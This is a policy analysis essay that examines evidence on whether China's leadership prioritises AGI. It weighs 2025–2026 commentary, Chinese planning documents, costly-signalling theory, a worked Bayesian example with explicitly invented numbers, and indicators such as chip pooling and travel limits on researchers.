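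Even so, the method can detect changes that word counts miss. China described its Zero-COVID restrictions in 2020 as epidemic control, and described lifting them in 2022 in terms of economic growth and social stability. A count of epidemic-control terms would not have shown that the 2022 document reversed the 2020 one. AI policy could change in the same way, for instance if officials began to fund work on AGI as scientific discovery or brain research. According to Terrazas, George also considered qualitative inference stronger than counting. The wartime analysts often relied on slight changes in wording that would barely affect a word count.

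### Technology plans and their results

Two Chinese technology plans allow a simpler check, because they set numerical targets and enough time has passed to judge them.

*Made in China 2025*, a manufacturing plan the State Council issued in 2015, set targets for Chinese suppliers to provide 40 per cent of core components and key materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. The targets covered many industries, but analysts have most often applied them to chips, where China fell far short. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China produced 16.7 per cent of the chips sold there in 2021, by value, and forecast only 21.2 per cent for 2026. Chinese-owned companies produced just 6.6 per cent in 2021.

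Electric vehicle sales, by contrast, exceeded the official target. In 2020 the State Council set a target for electric and other "new energy" vehicles to make up about 20 per cent of new vehicle sales by 2025. Their share had already reached about 41 per cent in 2024, according to the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers.

Beijing was clearly trying to succeed in chips as well as cars, despite the different results. The state's main chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. But chips are harder to make than electric cars, and the United States was restricting China's access to the equipment. In both industries, the plans accurately indicated where the state would direct its effort, but they were a poor guide to what it would achieve.

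*Made in China 2025* alarmed Washington, and by 2019 the premier had dropped the name from the annual work report. But the leadership was still pursuing the goal, and the second and larger round of the chip fund came that same year. Analysts who track set phrases might have wrongly concluded that Beijing was abandoning the policy, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the absence of AGI from a readout or a work report.

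*Made in China 2025* was prominent before it disappeared from official texts, with targets, funds and many local plans. General AI has never had that kind of prominence. The chip case shows that Beijing can stop mentioning an established programme, but it doesn't show that Beijing usually has a hidden programme when it says nothing about a subject.

### Applying these lessons to AGI

George's reasoning about preparation applies quite directly to AGI. The Nazi leadership had to prepare Germans for some of its actions, but China's leaders could pay for a large training run without preparing the public. If they doubted that the work would succeed, they would have a further reason to say little. We would therefore expect sparse official language about AGI both from a government that was trying to build it without much confidence and from one that was not trying.

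The FCC's failure over North Africa shows the risk of watching only the Channel. Analysts who search Chinese plans only for the standard term for general AI run the same risk, because they could easily miss the instruction on brain-inspired intelligence.

Other parts of the method cannot be applied to Chinese documents. George could check an inference against Goebbels's diary, but nobody outside the leadership has an equivalent for the Politburo. The nearest substitute is the occasional speech that *Qiushi* later publishes in full, but editors have approved these speeches too, so they cannot show what the leaders wanted to keep secret.

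Disagreement over what AGI means makes predictions about whether China will pursue it harder to score than predictions of military action. Nobody disputes that Chinese troops entered Vietnam in February 1979. But by 2030, two analysts could agree on every chip China had bought and every model it had trained, and still disagree about whether it had been trying to build AGI.

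## Why commentary has leaned towards the applied reading, and the case against it

Foreign commentators were arguing about China and AGI long before anyone had agreed how to judge the answer, and until 2026 published opinion leaned towards the applied reading. One reason is that most of them were responding to American claims that China was racing to build AGI first, which is the most demanding of the four claims about intent. Refuting that claim doesn't show that China's leaders don't want AGI, but it is easy to move from the first conclusion to the second.

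### The debate in 2025

ChinaTalk's staged debate collected arguments from early 2025. The newsletter decided that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, because there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. This verdict depends on a strict definition of "AGI-pilled", which covered only people who expected AI to surpass humans at essentially all cognitive tasks within years, not decades, and who thought this justified large-scale investment. Leaders who wanted AGI but expected it in 2045 would not meet this definition.

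ChinaTalk also said its own question was flawed, because founders who dream of AGI, cautious investors and practical officials do not all want the same thing. It limited the debate to what China wants, not what it could achieve, and warned that the picture might change.

*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), a May 2025 paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a simpler argument. Rinehart took the central message of the April study session from a state television headline about self-reliance and applications, and concluded that Beijing gives adoption priority over AGI. Rinehart also cited an earlier ChinaTalk report that most delegates at the 2024 session of the legislature saw AGI as a distant goal. That report concerns how near the delegates thought AGI was, rather than its priority, and they do not set AI policy.

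*China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* followed in The Wire China in September, written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, who had contributed to DigiChina's forum on the study session. They addressed all four claims. They denied that China was racing and found that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. They reported that most influential policy advisers saw current AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They said it was unclear whether the top leaders saw AGI as a desirable goal. The headline says that China isn't racing but omits this uncertainty about its leaders' views.

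The same month, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment noted in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the new AI Plus policy document did not cite AGI as the source of the changes it promised. Sheehan's main argument was that AI Plus would be the Party's largest effort in the coming years to mobilise scarce money, chips, talent and official attention, so pointing it at applications was "likely a sign" that applications were still the top priority. Sheehan acknowledged that a hidden AGI programme could not be ruled out.

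The frontier reading had fewer defenders. Hannas and colleagues at CSET had published their study of Wuhan in May. CSET also replied to opinion pieces by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre. It agreed that American companies concentrate too narrowly on large language models, but objected that China had "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and was following several routes to it while spreading AI through society. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute that publishes on China, made the most ambitious version of this argument in October 2025.

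### What changed in 2026

The fullest statement of the applied reading, *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), appeared a month before the five-year plan. It offered three explanations for Beijing's apparent lack of interest in AGI: Chinese officials doubt that current methods will lead to it soon, they see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and people in China do not generally believe that the first country to reach AGI will win everything. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that Chinese teams can rapidly copy a technical path once someone has proved that it works. The third explanation fits a leadership that wants AGI and is content to come second.

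In April Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, went further in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He said the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to strengthen many sectors (Chan 2026). This implies that they do not want AGI at all, which is a stronger claim than saying it is not their priority. It is hard to reconcile with a plan that had just called for exploring paths to general AI, unless "general AI" there means something well short of AGI.

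*China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings commentary from the same year, is easier to defend. It describes Chinese developers as competing in three races instead of one, over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. That is mainly a claim about priorities. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast recorded in June, Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". The other guest, R. David Edelman, a former White House official, also thought "race" was too simple a word. But he said the idea was more "baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where politicians use it to justify policies after the fact.

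By then, some specialists had reconsidered the applied reading because of the five-year plan. Qian recalled that many observers had felt "thank god" relief at China's focus on the economy, because it gave the United States time to extend its lead or safety research time to catch up. Qian called Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", but found the applied reading harder to sustain after the plan listed general AI separately from general-purpose large models.

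Qian also argues that Chinese scientists who believe in AGI are gaining influence at the top. As evidence, Qian notes that the plan's pairing of general and specialised models mirrors an idea that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, presented in 2024 as a path to AGI. The two are similar, but the industry ministry had used the same pairing in June 2025 when discussing factories, so the drafters could have taken it from there without thinking about AGI.

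On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A later article in The Wire China said that K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 had shocked people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier. It called this belief a misconception that came from treating Beijing's interest in economic uses as proof that China was "not AGI-pilled".

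In September Thompson wrote that the old certainty was weakening, and cited Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks and Chinese research on AI that manages its own improvement. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that he was "an outlier" in thinking Chinese companies more committed to AGI than most people believe.

Apart from the clause in the five-year plan, nearly all of this new evidence concerns companies and scientists, whereas the sceptical judgements of 2025 were mostly about the government. Part of the apparent shift in opinion therefore comes from a change in who is being discussed.

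| Author | Whose intentions | Desire | Nearness | Priority | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | Mainly the government | Some founders want AGI | No clear evidence that officials expect it soon | No | Little evidence |
| Rinehart, May 2025 | Policymakers | Not addressed | Distant, for most delegates | Adoption first | For adoption only |
| The Wire China, September 2025 | Leaders and advisers | Unclear | Advisers doubt it | No | No |
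| Sheehan, September 2025 | The Party | Not addressed | Not addressed | Probably applications first | Not addressed |
| Jamestown Foundation, October 2025 | The Party-state | Yes | Attainable, no date | Yes | Yes |
| Chan, April 2026 | Policymakers | No | Not addressed | No | Several others instead |
| Qian, 2026 | Beijing and scientists | Curious | Slow route expected | Not yet | Not yet |
| Chorzempa, in Thompson, September 2026 | Companies | Yes | Not addressed | Stronger than most believe | Fast followers |

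### The Jamestown Foundation's argument

Jamestown's article, published before the five-year plan, describes a continuous policy. The State Council put general AI into its 2017 plan. Xi then gave it political weight in the study sessions of 2018 and 2025, local governments built programmes around it, and AI Plus made it a national goal. In this account, the state pursued frontier research and wide use throughout as two parts of one strategy. The article quotes the original Chinese for most of these steps, so readers can check them.

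| Source | Chinese quoted | Meaning | Names general AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | A research topic on mathematical models | Yes, on the likelier parse |
| Xi, 2018 | 勇闯人工智能科技前沿的“无人区” | Venture into the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI | No |
| Beijing measures, 2023 | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | Explore new paths to general AI | Yes |
| Xi, 2025 | 占领先机、赢得优势 | Take the lead and gain an advantage | No |
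| Industry ministry, June 2025 | 通用大模型和行业专用大模型 | General and industry-specific large models | No |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | 新一代智能终端、智能体 | New-generation intelligent devices and agents | No |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | 智能原生企业 | Companies built around AI from the start | No |

The Jamestown Foundation infers too much from the 2017 phrase. It treats the phrase as part of the official definition of "new-generation AI", and then assumes that later uses of that broader term include AGI. But the phrase is one topic in a long list of research subjects. If every item on the list were part of the definition, a leader who mentioned new-generation AI would be endorsing all of them, and the remark would not be evidence of support for AGI in particular.

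Xi's language does show ambition. In 2018 he asked for "transformative, disruptive" breakthroughs, which go beyond what installing more cameras or chatbots requires. But AI has frontiers other than general AI, and Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term for general AI in 2018, but maintains that his speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". For 2025, it translates 占领先机 as "seize the decisive opportunity", although the Chinese has no word for "decisive". 先机 means an early opening or the initiative, which one can also seize in chips or robots.

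Jamestown describes April 2025 as Xi's next major intervention after 2018. Strangely, it omits the Politburo statement that would have best supported its argument, the April 2023 call for attention to general AI by name.

The premise about local programmes holds up better, because Beijing, Anhui, Inner Mongolia and Shanghai all used the term in official titles. The Chinese Academy of Sciences did too, when its Institute of Software set up a centre for "AGI high-performance software" in 2024 to study how large models work and develop software for parallel computing. These programmes show that the label was respectable and useful. They are weaker evidence of what the Politburo wanted, because many officials had local reasons for choosing it. Shanghai's notice also came out a few days before the April 2025 study session. Jamestown takes this timing, together with the new software centre, as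 a sign that the Party now thought AGI attainable, but the dates alone don't establish that.

The last step is the weakest. The passages Jamestown quotes from AI Plus are about devices, agents, scientific models and companies built around AI. The connection to AGI is in Jamestown's own words, such as "applied AGI" and its description of those companies as having "operating logics rooted in general intelligence". It also quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, calling AGI a certainty, and takes this as evidence of what the Party-state believes, although Wu was speaking for a company that sells AI.

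So Jamestown's chronology does not show that AGI became a top state priority by August 2025, but its point about strategy still holds. Applications and frontier research need not compete, and a government can promote one without rejecting the other. Xi asked for both in the same speech in 2025, and the AI Plus Opinions include support for new model architectures. Applications can also fund research and supply data for it. Wu argues that AI will improve faster as it moves into the physical world, because written records contain only what people have already expressed. American companies sell products while trying to build AGI, and few people take those sales as evidence against that goal.

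The two goals still compete for some resources. A chip running a model for customers can't train a new one at the same time, and China has too few good chips. Jamestown therefore goes too far in calling the two parts of the strategy inseparable.

### Weaknesses in the applied reading

Supporters of the applied reading have also relied on selective quotation. Rinehart quotes the parts of the April 2025 readout about industry, international cooperation and policy support, but not those about basic theory and high-end chips. Even the headline Rinehart cites puts self-reliance before applications.

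Popular versions of the applied reading are cruder. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, an Axios briefing from September, VandeHei (2026) cites the number of times AI appears in the five-year plan and describes a goal of integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. The 90 per cent target is for the adoption of intelligent devices, agents and other applications. VandeHei also wrote that China doesn't worry much about rogue AI ending humanity, but this was before *Qiushi* printed its warning about human survival on 16 November.

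A more serious problem is that commentary treats the documents' silence on AGI as evidence for the applied reading. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) emphasises that AI Plus never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and Chan makes the same point about AI Plus and the 2025 study session. But a policy for spreading AI would probably leave out AGI whether or not the leadership wanted AGI.

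When official texts do contain the Chinese term, Chan suggests that it means something closer to general-purpose AI. That may be right in some cases. But if texts without the term support the applied reading, and the term is given a mundane meaning wherever it appears, hardly any document could count against that reading. Jamestown makes the opposite mistake when it finds AGI in passages that do not mention it.

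ChinaTalk's Skeptic cited a 2023 *People's Daily* commentary to argue for the more modest sense of "general AI", and Chan repeated the point. But the passage Chan quotes says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can draw inferences "like a person" (像人一样). Both phrases suggest something close to AGI. The example that follows is more modest, a system that combines text, images and speech and uses past experience to solve new problems. The commentary therefore does not settle what the Politburo meant, but it supports the modest reading much less than the Skeptic claimed. Chan's repetition of the point also shows that when several analysts agree, they may all be relying on one newsletter's reading of the Chinese.

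The behaviour of Chinese AI companies makes it hard to extend conclusions about "Beijing" to "China" as a whole. The Brookings commentary says that these companies discuss AGI less than American ones do, "with some exceptions", and names Liang and Wu. In February Chan had named the leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba as openly pursuing AGI, a list that includes most of China's best-known model developers. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI. Chan acknowledges these ambitions and calls their contrast with official policy a puzzle, but they fit poorly with his statement to Congress that the Chinese AI industry "as a whole" is more focused on other goals.

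We also can't infer a preference from what companies do when they lack chips, as Chan recognises in his testimony. His best evidence for a real choice is that Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, even after Washington relaxed its controls. A government that expected AGI within two years would hardly turn away good chips, but one that expected it in fifteen might, to build an industry that foreigners could not cut off. Chan himself calls China's effort to make its own chips "Manhattan Project-like". The import limits are therefore strong evidence against a near-term race, but weak evidence about whether the leaders want AGI eventually.

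Supporters of the applied reading also point to the lack of state money for AGI, but a lack of money can just as easily mean that a government is weak or distracted as that it is indifferent. By the same test, AI Plus might look insincere too. When Sheehan assessed it, local governments were short of cash, and private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Sheehan doubted that the policy would speed up adoption much, but not that the Party wanted adoption.

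Even with these faults, the applied reading has the better case on what the Party prioritises. Sheehan's argument is based on where the Party directed its largest campaign, so it doesn't depend on what the documents leave out or how they are translated. The import limits also support this reading. The case becomes much weaker when writers extend it to what the Party wants, as Chan did before Congress.

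### Who gains from each story

Some advocates of the race story profit from it. Transformer reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the military, used the Chinese threat to argue for bigger defence budgets. Security hawks inside government also benefit, since a race to a decisive weapon justifies export controls and emergency spending.

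People who want the United States to slow down, by contrast, have a reason to show that China isn't racing. Thompson describes an argument against slowing down that is common among people who work on AI: the United States can't do so unless China does, and China won't. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke end their article with a call for cooperation between the two countries, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper on which Transformer based its account of the race story. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* likewise calls for a new American approach and questions the idea of AGI as a decisive weapon. It argues that competitors could copy AGI, as they copied the atomic bomb within four years.

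The applied reading of Beijing can support arguments for lighter regulation and looser export controls, as well as for slowing AI development. If AGI is not the goal, the case for keeping chips from China is weaker, which suits Nvidia, a critic of export controls. Rinehart uses the applied reading to warn that attention to AGI and regulation could hold American companies back.

Funding doesn't show who is right either. Transformer, an outlet that considers the race overstated, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It says the same foundation also funded CSET, the research centre behind some of the most detailed claims that China is pursuing AGI.

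These interests are a good reason to check quotations and translations, but they would exist whichever reading was correct. Altman would have had the same reason to mention a Chinese AGI project in 2017 if there had really been one, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke would presumably still want cooperation if China were racing. Beliefs about a race can also affect whether there is one. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that Washington's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. The applied reading could have been accurate that summer and become less accurate because Americans acted as if it were false.

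## What evidence would tell a real AGI goal from rhetoric

Supporters of both readings mostly assume that Chinese official documents, however vague, are honest about Beijing's priorities. But according to Sheehan, some analysts, including Julian Gewirtz, a historian who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, have asked whether the public focus on applications might hide the Party's real interest in AGI. If it does, the absence of AGI from the AI Plus Opinions is part of the deception, and reading such texts more closely won't uncover it.

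### Could AI Plus be a cover story?

Sheehan thinks it is reasonable to ask whether AI Plus is cover for a secret programme, and allows that such a programme may be receiving considerable resources. But a public plan also moves resources, because officials expect that acting on it will bring them better performance marks and faster promotion. After the 2017 AI plan, a branch of Beijing's police spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people on camera, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. A plan written to fool foreigners would have similar effects, because most of the officials carrying it out would not know it was a decoy. It would draw scarce money, chips and talent away from the programme it was meant to hide, so AI Plus cannot be mere cover.

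The Opinions also tell officials to assess the risk that AI poses to employment. Sheehan had not seen such a senior document address that risk directly. Drivers in Wuhan had already protested against Baidu's robotaxis. The instruction suggests sincerity, because people inventing a cover story would have little reason to raise the unemployment that AI might cause.

China could have a secret programme even if AI Plus is sincere. If the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, as ChinaTalk's Skeptic says, a cluster of 100,000 would have needed less than a tenth of that year's supply. The leadership could have spared that many without leaving hospitals and factories short. Sheehan's argument is therefore strong evidence about the leadership's priorities, but much weaker evidence that there is no secret programme.

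The smokescreen theory treats talk of applications as a disguise and talk of AGI as evidence of the real goal, so no document could count against the frontier reading. The theory also fits awkwardly with the five-year plan, since a government anxious to hide its interest in general AI could have left out the clause about it.

### What a secret programme could hide

The purpose of an AGI project would be the easiest part to conceal. Leaders could fund the work through the military or an existing institute, keep the goal out of every published plan and tell only a few people. China did something similar in the Mao era, when the "two bombs, one satellite" effort produced nuclear weapons and a satellite, largely in secret. ChinaTalk notes that Xi praises this style of mobilisation in the abstract, but found no sign in early 2025 that he had applied it to AGI.

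Hardware is harder to hide, because a cluster of 100,000 modern AI chips draws roughly 150 megawatts. Satellites can photograph its substations and cooling equipment, but not what the chips are computing. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), the state telecoms company China Mobile is deploying gigawatt-level computing parks. One such park could hold several clusters of that size and look from above like an ordinary cloud business. Foreign observers might therefore count the hardware fairly well and still not know whether anyone was using it to pursue AGI.

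A secret programme would also need people who know how to train frontier models, and most of them work for companies, where colleagues and investors would notice if they left. Beijing did not keep its AI secrets well in 2026. The press learned of a draft plan for national data centres, unpublished limits on researchers' travel, and what DeepSeek's founder had told investors privately, although there may be other secrets that did not leak.

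Secrecy also limits the form a programme can take. Leaders can't ask thousands of local officials to help with a programme they aren't allowed to know about. A secret project would have to be confined to a handful of laboratories, which could be enough to train a frontier model but would be far smaller than a national campaign.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Political scientists have long studied when to believe a government that has reasons to lie. In his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, Robert Jervis separated signals that a government can send "on the cheap" from indices, which are too costly, or too much a part of how the government works, to fake, as Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*. Scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals.

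*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying up front, as when they mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that will lose them support at home if they break it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. Real leaders sometimes do, which Fearon treats as a puzzle the model does not solve. Slantchev adds that one act can do both, since moving an army costs money and also makes it harder to back down.

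Public commitments probably bind leaders less in China than in a democracy, because voters and opposition parties there cannot punish a broken promise. The premier dropped *Made in China 2025* from the annual work report with no obvious penalty.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added two more types of cost. Instalment costs fall due over time, and reducible costs are those a government pays at the start but can later partly recover. In Quek's experiments, all four types could make a signal more credible when costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when low.

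Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these four types of costly signal to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET. Promising to test models ties hands, building the test facilities is a sunk cost, keeping account of the chips in data centres is an instalment cost, and investing in models that are easier to interpret is a reducible cost. The brief is mainly about how governments and companies can make their intentions believable to others, but Beijing is not trying to persuade foreigners that it wants AGI. Analysts of China are therefore looking for something closer to Jervis's indices, which here are things a government pursuing AGI would have to do whether or not anyone was watching.

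The useful evidence is an act that would make sense for a government seeking AGI but would be a waste for one that was not. Expense alone is not enough, because governments also spend heavily on projects unrelated to AGI, such as dams. The table applies this test to some Chinese examples.

| Example | Type | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| General AI clause in the five-year plan | Mostly cheap talk | Some interest in general AI |
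| 90 per cent AI adoption by 2030 | Loosely tied hands | Commitment to applications |
| Draft 2 trillion yuan plan for data centres | Sunk cost if adopted, partly reducible because operators can sell the capacity | Commitment to computing power and Chinese chips |
| Nationwide monitoring of computing power | Instalment cost | A wish to manage scarce chips |
| Travel approval for AI researchers | Instalment cost, paid in lost contacts and goodwill | The value Beijing puts on AI expertise |
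| State fund's possible stake in DeepSeek | Sunk cost if completed | Support for a company that says it is pursuing AGI |

Only the last comes close to passing the test. War on the Rocks said DeepSeek was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion, with the state-backed National AI Fund leading the round. If Liang Wenfeng's leaked remarks to investors are genuine, a state fund that invested would knowingly be paying for AGI research. It might still have other motives, such as keeping China's best-known laboratory in Chinese hands.

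*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) uses a model of crisis bargaining to show that mere statements by an adversary can also change beliefs about its intentions. In the model, threatened states can respond by arming or finding allies, among other ways, so a government has reason to be careful about sounding hostile. By this logic, the general AI clause is slightly more credible than a denial would be, because it could provoke tighter export controls. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's assurance that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition," quoted by ChinaTalk, carried no such risk. ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses it as diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid alarming Washington. That may be too harsh, but Ding could have said it just as easily if it were false.

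*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, raises two further problems. First, the gains from such AI may be so large that an aggressive government would make almost any sacrifice to look restrained until it had won. So even if China made large sacrifices to appear indifferent to AGI, this would not be fully convincing. Second, leaders are replaced or change their minds, so evidence about what China's leadership wanted in 2025 may be out of date by 2027, when the next Party Congress is due.

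### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule lets us compare a clause in a plan with a giant computing cluster as evidence of a real AGI goal. The figures below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose an analyst thinks the odds are 1 to 3 that building AGI is a priority for China's leaders, which is a probability of 25 per cent. The five-year plan then appears with its clause on general AI. The analyst judges that a leadership with this priority would include such a clause 90 per cent of the time. A leadership without it might do so 60 per cent of the time, perhaps to encourage scientists. The evidence multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two likelihoods:

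1/3 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of 33 per cent. The clause changes the analyst's estimate only a little, because it was quite likely to appear whether the goal was real or rhetorical.

Next, the analyst looks for a very large, centrally run cluster reserved for training frontier models. Suppose the chance of seeing one is 40 per cent if AGI is a priority, since the leaders might lack the chips or leave the work to companies. If AGI is not a priority, the chance is 2 per cent, because almost nobody would build one for other reasons. Finding one multiplies the odds that AGI is a priority by 20, to 10 to 1, or a probability of 91 per cent.

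If no cluster turns up, the probability that the AGI goal is real falls from 33 to 23 per cent, because the chance of not seeing one is 60 per cent if the goal is real and 98 per cent if it is rhetoric. But if Beijing would hide the cluster so well that outsiders had only a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, the 60 per cent becomes 90 per cent, and the probability falls only to about 31 per cent.

Analysts who start from different places can apply the same likelihoods:

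| | Starts at 10% | Starts at 25% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the clause | 14% | 33% | 60% |
| Then sees the cluster | 77% | 91% | 97% |
| Or sees no cluster, little secrecy | 9% | 23% | 48% |
| Or sees no cluster, heavy secrecy | 13% | 31% | 58% |

The clause widens the gap between the doubter and the believer from 40 points to 46. The cluster would raise them both above 75 per cent. This may explain why years of argument over documents have settled so little.

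Counting the same evidence twice would also inflate the estimate. If four provinces copied the clause into their own plans, an analyst who treated all five texts as independent would go from 25 to 72 per cent. But the provinces would have been repeating Beijing, so the estimate should still be close to 33 per cent.

Silence, likewise, is strong evidence only where we had good reason to expect a statement. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that the work had become secret. His inference was reasonable because physicists normally publish. We have much less reason to expect a Chinese plan for spreading AI through the economy to mention AGI. Suppose 90 per cent of governments that prioritised AGI would leave it out of such a plan, as would 95 per cent of those that did not. Its absence would then lower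 a 33 per cent probability that the government prioritises AGI to 32 per cent. It would be much more informative if DeepSeek and Moonshot, which regularly publish their models, suddenly stopped.

### Six things to watch

The indicators in the table are more informative than another mention of general AI would be. The "innocent explanation" is a reason an indicator might appear without an AGI programme.

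| Indicator | If AGI is a priority | If applications come first | Innocent explanation | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips pooled under central command | Huge training clusters for a few laboratories | Shared capacity for many users | Chips are scarce and many sit idle | Partly: a draft plan for a shared grid |
| Named lead body with a budget | One body with power over laboratories and chips | Economic planners in charge | Beijing often creates new bodies for favoured industries | No such body publicly known |
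| AGI milestones in officials' targets | Tests of what a system can do, with dates | Adoption rates and infrastructure | Officials relabel ordinary projects | None in the main national plans |
| Applications losing chips to training | Yes, probably with complaints from users | No | Companies need to train new products | No clear sign; Beijing city is adding capacity for applications |
| Secrecy and travel limits | Tightest around frontier research | Some protection of valuable technology | Fear of losing staff and know-how abroad | Yes, and tightening |
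| Official definition of general AI | Human-level ability | AI that can do several kinds of task | Standards bodies define many terms | No binding definition publicly known |

On chips, the nearest thing to central command is the draft data-centre plan. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the National Development and Reform Commission was leading work on it in June. The state would spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years to link scattered computing centres into one grid by 2028, mostly under China Mobile and China Telecom. That is about $59 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026. The industry ministry announced in September that it could already monitor computing power nationwide, China Daily reported.

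This grid should not be counted as the cluster in the worked example. Telecoms companies sell capacity to all kinds of customers, and a government interested only in applications would have good reason to use idle chips. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) describes computing as one part of an infrastructure programme that also covers electricity, water, telecoms, logistics and underground pipes. The draft's requirement that Chinese suppliers provide at least 80 per cent of the core technology also suggests that the government is willing to wait. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that limited domestic chip production could delay the 2028 timetable, a risk that a government racing to AGI would be reluctant to take. An order reserving a large block of the grid for one or two laboratories would be stronger evidence of an AGI goal.

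A lead body for AGI would be evidence of a real goal, but several organisations now have part of the job. The commission that drafted the data-centre plan also coordinates AI Plus, and Ding heads a central commission for all science and technology. On 20 October 2026 a new state company, China National Data Group, opened in the Xiong'an New Area near Beijing. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) gives its purpose as speeding up the development and use of data and supporting the country's AI ambitions. Better data would help a bank or a hospital as well as a frontier laboratory. A lead body could exist in secret, so finding one would be stronger evidence for an AGI goal than finding none would be against it.

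To be evidence of a real AGI goal, a target would have to describe an ability, such as carrying out a research project without human help, and make an official answerable for reaching it by a certain date. The words "general AI" would not be enough, since Anhui has already used the label to attract businesses. In June 2026 the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI and communications, with 17 tasks and goals for 2028 and 2030. The 2028 goals include intelligent network services at an internationally advanced level, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026). These are the sort of targets one would expect under the applied reading.

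**Training versus applications.** This is probably the best of the six tests, because training and applications compete for the same scarce chips. The public evidence is thin but favours applications. Deng (2026) reports in *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI "token factories"* that the city of Beijing aimed to add 50,000 petaflops of computing power in the second half of 2026. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so a token factory is a data centre that sells a model's output. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the new capacity would match about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for a serious training run if they were all in one place.

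But the boundary between the two uses is becoming less clear. Developers now train models partly on the models' own output, as Zhipu plans to do with its next one. A token factory could produce training data at night and answer customers' questions during the day. Analysts would need to know who was using the capacity, which is much harder to find out than the total.

The signs of **secrecy** have changed most. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. On 28 September it reported that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk's summary of that report notes that this is not a complete travel ban and that it is unclear whether the rule covers every restricted person's family. Officials reportedly plan to add more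 names over time. Beijing was also considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs, according to *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026).

A government with a secret AGI project would want such controls, but so would one that only feared losing valuable technology. Newtalk points out that China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state companies. Bloomberg, as relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, links the growing concern to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, which Beijing later forced Meta to undo. The travel limits also cover chip executives, whose work matters to Beijing whether or not it is pursuing AGI.

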